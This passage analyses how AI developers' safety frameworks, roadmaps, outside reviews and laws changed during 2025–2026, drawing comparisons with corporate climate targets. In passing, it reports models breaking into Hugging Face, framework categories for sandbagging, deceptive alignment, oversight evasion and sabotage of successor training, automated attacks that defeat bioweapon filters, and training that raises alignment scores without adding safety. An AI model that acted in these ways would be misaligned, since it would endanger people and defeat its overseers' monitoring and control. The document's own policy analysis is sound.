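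The 2025 revision added five research categories for dangers that OpenAI wanted to study before setting thresholds. One was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. Another was long-range autonomy, the ability at the centre of the later dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A third covered nuclear and radiological threats. This gave them a lower status than in the 2023 framework, which had tracked them together with biological and chemical threats.

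OpenAI added a requirement for Safeguards Reports, which would cover how a model's protections work and how OpenAI had tested them. Its earlier reports assessed what a model could do. OpenAI's internal advisory group would review both kinds of report before recommending a release.

### Anthropic's narrower security standard

Anthropic's policy used to group safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, combined filters against misuse with security against the theft of model weights. The security part covered theft by employees until 14 May 2025, when version 2.2 of the policy excluded employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

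Anthropic may have found during its preparations that it couldn't guarantee protection against trusted staff, and preferred an accurate promise to one it would break. Even if so, the company changed the standard to fit its safeguards. Under the old wording, it would have had to strengthen its security further or delay formal approval of the stronger safeguards.

The next version addressed insider threats again, but mainly as advice to the industry. For AI that automates research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers guard against malicious insiders who have the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan for such AI relies on record-keeping and AI monitoring.

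### Version 3.0 and its critics

That document, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level even if other developers did not. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from stricter measures it recommends for everyone but won't promise to take alone.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ greatly from its own plan on automated AI research. It recommends security that could stop even leading states from stealing a model, but in its own plan it promises research projects on that kind of security. So when Anthropic disclosed in November that it had crossed the threshold for this capability, its policy did not require the protection it considered necessary for the industry.

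Version 3.0 also dropped the cyber category, which had never had a threshold, and Anthropic stopped promising to look for the right one. Two months later, its Mythos Preview model completed the 32-step network attack, so a threshold had become more useful.

Other changes made the policy more demanding. Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. It aims to have independent outsiders review these reports. The policy also has a new threshold for AI systems that a company relies on so heavily that they could sabotage its work, for example by interfering with the training of their successors.

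Anthropic adopted the new approach mainly because of competition. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

A company can prepare for rivals with weaker safeguards without giving up its own promise in advance. Under its clause on rivals, OpenAI keeps its requirements until there is evidence that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic has reversed this default. It requires evidence before its rules become stricter, committing to follow the industry recommendations only where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

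Anthropic's second stated reason was that it could not yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold or which safeguards would be enough. The new recommendations ask developers for a "strong argument" that their models are safe, in place of the fixed levels. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic would itself decide which arguments were good. He concluded that the company had "almost no meaningful commitments" left about releasing models.

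Anthropic partly agrees with the first point. In its policy, it acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good risk assessment, and proposes that third parties eventually judge the arguments. Mowshowitz is right that the policy's text forces Anthropic to do little, but that doesn't predict what the company will do. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, though no rule clearly required it.

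### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind has mostly added to the risks its framework covers. Google DeepMind (2024) covered autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developer's. Version 3.0 added harmful manipulation in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented version 3.0 as an expansion based on work with outside experts.

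The latest version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), introduces lower thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels. The main biological threshold covers harm at "severe scale", and the new one covers attacks that would cause significant but less than severe harm. Another new level applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" a serious loss of human control. Under that wording, the company has the burden of showing that the model is safe.

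For misuse thresholds, Version 3.1 also raises the recommended security above the second level of a scale developed by RAND, a research organisation. The additions may include a dedicated insider risk team, background checks and round-the-clock incident response. Google DeepMind extended its protection against insiders a year after Anthropic had narrowed its own.

The framework lets Google DeepMind relax these rules case by case. The company may accept weaker security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below its main ones, as early warnings. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges that it is still far from the danger, the company may move the threshold. This is a sensible way to correct a false alarm, but if done repeatedly, the threshold would rise with each model instead of staying fixed.

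### OpenAI's rules after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI began another revision in August 2026, after two of its models broke into Hugging Face and early tests suggested that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both as reasons for an approach that "extends beyond" the existing framework.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or evaluations. Sol was rated High, so safeguards during development no longer apply only to models rated Critical. For Astra, OpenAI also requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools outside training and evaluations.

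If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The earlier framework allowed much more time and discretion to decide whether a safeguard had failed.

Under its new approach, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested smaller ones. The company first described several of these duties in blog posts. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier training run of this kind before continuing it. OpenAI called full safety cases, the structured arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to formalise the practice. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described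 the company's safeguards from research to public release.

This revision is good evidence that OpenAI learned from a failure, because it named the failure that prompted the revision and made the rules stricter. But it learned only after a real breach by a model it was not monitoring.

### What a change log can show

Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments without clear justification. For example, xAI's final framework of August 2025 left out the cyber thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate correction from a retreat.

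A useful entry would include the old and new wording, the evidence for the change and the latest test results under the old rule. With such an entry, xAI could have shown that its cyber tests were faulty, if they were, and readers could have judged whether the replacement covered the same danger. The test results matter most because a company has more reason to find fault with a threshold after a model has crossed it.

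Anthropic came closer to this with its upper biological threshold, because it acknowledged the problem with the literal wording months before changing it. The revision still meant that the company did not have to treat the threshold as crossed, but readers already knew that models had crossed it as originally worded.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework includes a change log with six notes on what is new. Only the note on security gives a purpose for the change. For the three earlier versions, the log has only dates and links. Autonomy was a separate area of risk in version 1.0 and no longer is, although the section on misalignment covers related dangers. The log doesn't mention this change, so readers have to compare the versions to find it.

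Changes may also not appear in a log if the wording stays the same. A company can reinterpret "severe scale" without editing the phrase, whereas xAI had to delete its 50% limit publicly. Stelling and colleagues recommend explicit risk limits partly because such limits make later weakening visible.

A framework's written duties could also stay the same while fewer people are responsible for carrying them out, for instance if a company breaks up the team assigned to them. OpenAI's 2023 framework assigned testing, forecasting and regular reports to the company's Preparedness team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

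### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with deadlines. These goals are the closest counterpart in AI safety to a bond target, because the company chooses the goal, the date and the test of success. Unlike a bond issuer, Anthropic pays nothing if it misses a goal. It describes the goals as "ambitious, yet achievable" and not as hard commitments.

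Its main purpose is to make departments work together on projects that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. Anthropic promises to grade its progress in public and to try not to weaken goals just because it can't reach them. The public version leaves out sensitive details, but all full-time employees can read the complete one, so they may be better able than outsiders to notice if the company quietly makes a goal easier.

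The table combines the goals and update log in Anthropic (2026) with the company's archive, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

| Goal | First deadline | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, logged on 2 April |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Prototype a highly secure workplace, first phase | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
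| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Met, logged on 8 July |
| Prototype a check on which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Outperform outsiders at defeating safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
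| Make many security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

Anthropic counted six of the seven closed goals as met. That rate is weak evidence of how difficult the goals were, because Anthropic did the grading and some of the goals were easy. The first required it only to select and begin one to three projects, and the second required a report that outsiders can't read. Anthropic had been "highly confident" of achieving both.

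Companies could keep some follow-up promises by announcing any decision at all. Anthropic promised that after the data retention report it would either publish a new goal or announce that it wasn't setting one. It announced that it wasn't, saying that a larger project was under way and that another public deadline wouldn't help. In October it set a goal on the pace of AI development, due in January 2027, which it can meet by publishing either a policy proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one.

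The secure workplace project was harder. It was meant to simulate development work under extreme security, with isolated networks and physical protection. The first phase required only a list of the necessary components and an early estimate of costs and timing. On 5 May, ten days before this phase was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months. It wanted the staff to work on broader security improvements, and after early discussions it doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years.

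By October, Anthropic had gone beyond the first phase in some respects. It had built test environments, measured the effect on productivity and planned to run some models in isolation soon. But it had not focused on physical security, which was a stated part of the project. The delay therefore looks more like a change of priorities than an attempt to avoid the work, although "broadly achieved" is a generous grade.

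In July, Anthropic changed a deadline on the page from 15 to 30 September and called the earlier date a typing error. The May version of the page (Anthropic, 2026) supports that explanation, rather than an unannounced extension, because the update log already showed 30 September while the list of goals showed 15 September.

### The goal that Anthropic retired

Claude's constitution is Anthropic's public description of the character and principles it wants its models to have. The retired goal was for Anthropic to keep this document current, check samples of its training data against it, and test whether its models followed it. The company also promised to challenge its own evidence "thoroughly", for example by training misaligned models and checking whether its tests detected the misalignment.

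Anthropic reported that it had kept the document current and that studies of models' internal workings were now an important part of its assessments. It had challenged its evidence less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped checking training data routinely, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

Anthropic seems to have largely completed the work on models' internals, which it had been only moderately confident of finishing. It fell short on the part that included challenging its own evidence, even though it had been highly confident about that part. This is some evidence that the goal was demanding, because a company that had set itself an easy goal would be unlikely to miss the part it was most sure of.

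The reason for ending the data checks is weaker. Anthropic designed them to find serious inconsistencies that Claude could detect. If they find nothing, the data may be sound or Claude may be unable to see the problem. Planting known errors in a sample would help show which is true.

Anthropic closed the goal 18 days after its deadline and called it retired, although the company's own account shows that it missed part of the goal. Anthropic published an explanation, unlike the companies that dropped their climate targets without any announcement. Under a bond with the same terms, the target would still have counted as missed on 1 October.

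In the Roadmap, Anthropic expected to meet most of its goals, including systematic checks on alignment, by the time its models reached the policy's threshold of automating or greatly accelerating research. Twenty-two days after retiring the alignment goal, it disclosed that it had crossed that threshold. Two of the other goals it had expected to meet by then were still open. Retiring the alignment goal removed its deadline, but alignment assessments continued.

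### Why Anthropic met its red-teaming goal early

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's red-teaming goal was to do at least as well as its bug bounty participants at defeating its filters against chemical and biological weapons requests. It finished in 72% of the time it had allowed.

Anthropic tested its automated system on the same eight questions it had used in bounties between April and September. For each question, the system had to get answers past three generations of the filters, making 24 tests in total. It beat the best human attempt in 23 tests and matched it in the other. Each test took the system 24 to 48 hours, while people had taken weeks or months.

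Chance can't easily explain so large a margin. The 24 contests weren't independent, because each question appeared three times. But even if they counted as only eight, a system no better than the best human would have had a 1 in 256 chance of winning them all.

Luck could also have played a part because AI models became much better at hacking during 2026, and an automated attacker probably improved with them. Anthropic didn't know in February how quickly this would happen, and described the goal as a research problem on which progress would be hard to predict. But a developer that expects rapid progress can set a goal that its next models will make easier to meet, much as a company can set an emissions target that it will meet just because the power grid gets cleaner.

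How easy the goal was depends on how well the method worked at the start, and Anthropic published no starting score. The company was only moderately confident in February, which suggests that it had not already met the goal, although it had a technical approach in mind. If the early system won two of 24 contests, the method improved a lot in eight months, but if it won 20, Anthropic had almost met the goal before announcing it. Finishing early shows that Anthropic allowed more time than it needed, but without a starting score, it does not show how much effort the work took.

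The test set a high standard by requiring results better than the best of many human attempts. But Anthropic compared results only for the biological filters, even though the goal also mentioned chemical weapons. It also judged for itself that its findings met the agreed measure of being "more substantial in aggregate". Publishing the weaknesses would be dangerous, but an independent reviewer could compare the two sets in private.

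After finishing the goal early, Anthropic removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October without setting a harder version, and added two policy goals and two areas of security work. It may still improve the system, since an automated attacker is useful for testing each new filter. But the original goal only required the system to find weaknesses, and no public deadline now requires Anthropic to fix them.

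The goal also didn't measure whether the filters were switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contract workers had access to models without them. A setting intended for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging of suspicious requests. Outside vendors vetted the workers, and Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have been hired by one of them. Anthropic could meet its target in full even though the target left out a serious risk, as can happen with a bond that covers only a company's direct emissions.

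## Do outside reviewers, testers and laws make targets harder?

Anthropic chose its own Roadmap goals, set the deadlines and graded the results. Outsiders can instead approve a target, check the data or run the test, and governments can punish a company that breaks its own rules. Researchers have far more evidence about outside checks on climate targets than on AI targets, because they can compare thousands of companies with and without those checks.

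### Climate targets that outsiders approve

The Science Based Targets initiative can reject a company's emissions target, which gives it more power than a bond reviewer, who usually grades whatever the issuer has chosen. Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu (2026) studied more than 22,000 listed companies from 2014 to 2023 in *The anatomy of decarbonizing firms*. They estimate that adopting a science-based target reduces a company's emissions intensity (emissions divided by revenue) by an extra 1.26% a year, and present this as a causal effect.

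That comes to about 6% over five years and 27% over 25 years. A company that wants to cut its emissions by 90% in 25 years must reduce them by about 9% a year, so the target covers only a small part of the necessary reduction.

A causal estimate has to separate the effect of the target from differences between companies that seek approval and those that don't. These differences seem large. The average footprint rose by 6% a year across the whole sample but fell by 4% a year among companies with approved targets. If these figures and the 1.26% measure emissions in the same way, the target explains only about an eighth of this 10-point gap.

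Companies with a record of setting and meeting ambitious targets were more likely to adopt science-based ones, according to a 2021 study by Freiberg, Grewal and Serafeim cited in *On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting* (Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon, 2024). Coqueret and colleagues cite the same study as finding that adopters tended to set stricter goals and invest more in cutting emissions. Outside approval may therefore make targets harder, but mainly for companies that were already good at meeting them. Coqueret and colleagues also cite research by Bolton and Kacperczyk which found that the largest emitters tend to stay out of the Science Based Targets initiative or choose weaker targets based on emissions intensity.

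### Companies that pay for a check of their emissions data

Approving a target doesn't guarantee that a company measures its emissions correctly. Some companies pay an independent organisation to check these measurements, a service called assurance. Berg and colleagues used data on listed companies from 2016 to 2021 to compare the effects of assurance and approved targets. The table shows how direct emissions changed in the following year.

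| Company has | Total emissions | Emissions intensity |
|---|---|---|
| An approved target | −5.1% | No significant change |
| Assurance | −7.6% | −3.3% |
| An approved target, after allowing for assurance | No significant change | No significant change |

Companies with approved targets seemed to cut their total emissions, but the link disappeared once Berg and colleagues controlled for assurance. Controlling for targets hardly changed the results for assurance.

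Companies with assurance also reported emissions intensity 9.5% higher than those without it. Berg and colleagues suggest that companies without assurance may use favourable assumptions or leave out some of their emissions. If so, assurance works like a costly signal in economic theory. A company that intends to cut emissions accepts a worse figure today to show it is serious, while one with no such plans would rather avoid the check. The check itself may then cause little of the later fall in emissions.

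The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Berg and colleagues counted only net-zero targets and targets to cut emissions by more than 75%, and few listed companies had approved targets by the end of 2021. With so few cases, they could easily have missed an effect as small as 1.26% a year. Coqueret and colleagues had ten years of data instead of six, but their sample includes emissions that data providers estimated for companies that reported none. They found that such estimates often differ substantially from reported figures and depend little on a company's targets, so including them could hide some of the effect.

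### Base years under the initiative's current rules

An outside body can also limit a company's choice of baseline. SBTi's *Target Base Year Assessment* (2026), a chapter of version 2.0 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard, requires a company at the start of each target-setting cycle to use the most recent year with comprehensive data as the base year for its near-term targets.

General Mills voluntarily chose 2020 as the base year for its bond. This rule would have prevented Tesco from using 2015 as the base year for a new near-term target in 2021, and so from counting six years of earlier cuts.

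The rule is less effective against a company whose emissions have risen. Chanel's Scope 3 emissions were 829,000 tonnes in 2018 and 926,000 in 2024. A 10% cut from the 2024 level would leave 833,000 tonnes, slightly more than Chanel emitted in 2018. The initiative tries to prevent this by expecting companies to show continued progress across cycles, and it calls a new base year "a continuation, not a reset".

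Regular updates could also bring back the ratchet effect. Suppose the initiative required a 20% cut in every cycle, and a company that started at 100 tonnes cut to 60 instead of 80. Its next target would be 48 tonnes instead of 64. The company would have a reason to postpone some cuts until the next cycle, unless the initiative gave it credit for being ahead.

Two other rules restrict how companies can adjust the figures. Companies must recalculate the base year after significant changes to their structure or methods. Those in the standard's Category A must also have an independent party check their base-year emissions, while SBTi only encourages this for Category B. Berg and colleagues' results suggest that requiring independent checks could matter as much as approving the target.

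### What METR could see at Anthropic

No organization approves AI developers' thresholds in this way. The nearest equivalent is a review of the developer's argument that its models are safe enough. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports three times in 2026.

| Review | Subject | What METR could use | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Automated research, February report | The report and some private material | Risk very low, but evidence inadequate |
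| 20 October | Misalignment, August report | The internal report only | Risk probably low, but evidence inadequate |
| 5 November | Automated research, August report | The private report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but threshold plausibly crossed |

The October review concerned misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on several linked claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave.

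Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. Their conclusion is therefore temporary, because the support for it weakens as models become more capable.

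They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. If the methods would give the same result for a dangerous model, they can't show that a model is safe. Anthropic itself had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document.

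Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" because they saw only the internal report and could not inspect Anthropic's systems. Examples in that report that were missing from the public version still led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all their conclusions.

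The May review shows that an outsider can find specific errors. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too crude to provide much evidence about risk. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, but other evidence about the model persuaded it that the risk was very low. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the review. Outside scrutiny therefore seems to have improved the evidence but did not change the threshold.

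### How independent METR is

Anthropic gave METR much more access for the November review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out five days before Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. The review may have encouraged the disclosure, but the planned share sale gave Anthropic a separate legal reason to disclose.

Greater access also meant more confidential information to protect. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this was to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kind of evidence was missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, especially because METR acknowledged that much of the hidden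 evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR understaffed and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

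In the reviews that followed, METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and questioned whether the company had already crossed a threshold, which is evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly. The objection that METR lacks authority remains, because it could not make Anthropic add a safeguard or delay a model. A bank supervisor, which Anthropic's chief executive used as a comparison, has legal powers and doesn't need the bank's permission to be there.

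### The UK's cyber tests

A government tester can check a developer's rating with a test that the developer didn't design. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm SpecterOps built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network follows many recommended security practices, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI's earlier test, which Claude Mythos Preview first completed in April, simulated a small, weakly defended network. The table draws on AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

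| Model | OpenAI's cyber rating | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The test fits the part of OpenAI's definition about new kinds of attack, because the models had to find their own way into a hardened network, and AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build tools. It is weaker evidence on the alternative condition, which is about unknown flaws in real critical systems.

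The test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, which is appropriate because the threshold concerns capability before safeguards. But nobody defended the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real, actively defended company might be harder to attack.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had already announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. A company has little reason to exaggerate a rating that brings extra duties, so AISI's agreement doesn't show that OpenAI would be equally candid about a crossing it wanted to avoid. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. Some experts thought Sol had crossed the Critical threshold when it took part in the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI rated it High. Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which supports OpenAI's rating, although one simulated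 network isn't enough to confirm it, and a more capable model had also taken part in the breach.

Outside testers can misjudge difficulty too. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and its chief executive said the institute had expected the range to last much longer. Two models have already solved it in every completed run, so it would have been a poor fixed threshold for future models. But AISI can build a harder test without worrying about delaying a product of its own.

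### What the laws require

AISI's finding had no automatic legal consequence. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have made some parts of frontier frameworks compulsory but let developers choose most of their own thresholds.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer defines thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests its models, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. The developer must review it every year and, after a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The justification addresses a weakness of earlier framework revisions, which often left outsiders to guess why a rule had disappeared.

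*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design suitable practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what the companies say. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. In the EU, developers can voluntarily follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

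| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish safety protocols and follow them | Write a framework, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Who chooses the thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, but they must be measurable |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher |

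California's largest fine for one violation is smaller than the $1.25 million a year that General Mills would have paid for missing its bond target. The fine alone would not deter a developer that could save $200 million by skipping safeguards, as in the earlier example. An EU fine could, because a developer with €20 billion in annual sales could owe up to €600 million, although the EU would first have to prove a breach.

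A legal duty can still make breaking a promise worse for a developer in other ways. A formal finding against it could harm its reputation, drive away customers or help people sue it. SB 53 also gave the Midas Project a legal basis for its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Whether binding rules make frameworks vaguer

If the law punishes developers for breaking their own rules, they may write rules that are harder to break. For example, a developer might replace a promise to stop at a particular test score, which it could break by one percentage point, with a promise to make an overall judgement, which it could almost always argue it had kept.

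As an invented example, suppose a developer faces a 50% chance of a $1 million fine if its rule is precise and a 10% chance if it is vague. Vague wording then saves the developer an expected $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. Any pressure towards vagueness in California is therefore more likely to come from lawsuits, bad publicity or lawyers' general caution than from the fine. In the EU, fines are large enough to matter on their own.

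Some revisions fit the argument. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced fixed safeguard levels in its recommendations with a call for a "strong argument" that models are safe. In June, xAI removed its two numerical limits and promised an overall judgement instead. But both companies may have had other reasons. Anthropic cited competition and immature tests, and some of xAI's models had already exceeded its limit on dishonesty. xAI had also kept both limits in December 2025, when it knew the law was about to take effect.

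Taken together, the main revisions described earlier suggest the opposite. Three came before California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Two of those loosened the rules and one had mixed effects. Five came after the law took effect. Three of those made the rules stricter and two had mixed effects. The numbers are small, and models also became more dangerous over this period, which gave developers another reason to tighten their rules. Strict rules can also be vague, so the count doesn't directly test the argument.

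Safety frameworks were often vague before the law existed. Stelling and colleagues gave most developers very low scores for numerical thresholds in frameworks that companies wrote before the law applied. OpenAI also wrote the disputed clause on misalignment safeguards in April 2025, so the law can't have caused its ambiguity. If anything, the threat of being found in violation pushed OpenAI to promise clearer wording.

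A developer can also avoid binding itself by putting precise promises outside its framework, without making the framework vaguer. In a separate post, OpenAI described its rule that staff have 30 minutes to rule out a serious security breach. Such a promise may be useful, but it is less clear that a law requiring a developer to follow its framework covers it.

The evidence so far doesn't show that binding rules have made frameworks vaguer. A better test would score the 2025 and 2026 frameworks on the same criteria, ideally with a comparison group of developers that the law doesn't cover. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of vagueness by specifying how much detail a framework must contain. The EU code does some of this by requiring measurable levels of risk, while Singer and colleagues say California still has to decide how much detail is necessary.

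### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Outside reviewers and laws let each developer keep its own thresholds, so a strict developer can still lose business to a lenient one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for common limits. They want companies to keep building more capable AI for its benefits to science, business and security, but to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

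*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, quotes the post's two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is calculated from the probability that the model gave to each word, or part of a word, that actually came next:

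perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it 25% has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

Perplexity is easy to measure and can be compared across models that differ in many ways, provided that every developer uses the same text and unit, such as whole words. The text must also stay secret, because a model that has seen it in training will predict it too well. A larger problem is that perplexity doesn't measure any specific danger. Further training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so two models with the same perplexity could need very different safeguards. The expected-harm method focuses on harm itself but depends on uncertain estimates.

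*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. That test relates more directly to danger than a perplexity score does. But the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes concludes that the proposal is "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

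That is too dismissive of the second principle, which would require developers to prove that safeguards are sufficient before they continue. The first principle deserves more suspicion, because its limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. If "human abilities" include what people can do with AI, each new model could raise the limit for the next one, as with a moving baseline in an uplift trial.

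The argument for a shared limit is strong if every developer would prefer safer models but none wants to fall behind. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost" in the company's words. A common rule would impose similar burdens on its rivals. The proposal also fits the theory that industries volunteer modest joint rules to prevent stricter laws, but OpenAI has not tried to keep governments out entirely. Altman asked the UN Security Council in September for shared national standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has gone further by proposing legislation with compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development.

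Agreeing on a common standard also has risks. A standard that every developer can accept may be no stricter than the weakest existing framework, as with the common threshold for automated research that Anterola and colleagues derived from three companies' texts. If the shared threshold is set at the wrong level, every developer will make the same mistake.

Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, thinks the industry will probably need shared, enforced standards but that it doesn't yet know enough to write them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Developers may also have trained their models in ways that improve alignment scores without making the models safer. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that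 scientists can judge both the investigators and the companies, and so that rival developers can copy methods that work.

Her argument is a reason for regulators to demand evidence before they fix a permanent threshold, but if they waited for settled science, developers would stay in charge of the limits in the meantime. Regulators could avoid some of this delay by setting a provisional limit with a fixed review date. They could tighten or loosen it as evidence arrived, and developers would have to argue for a change instead of making one themselves.
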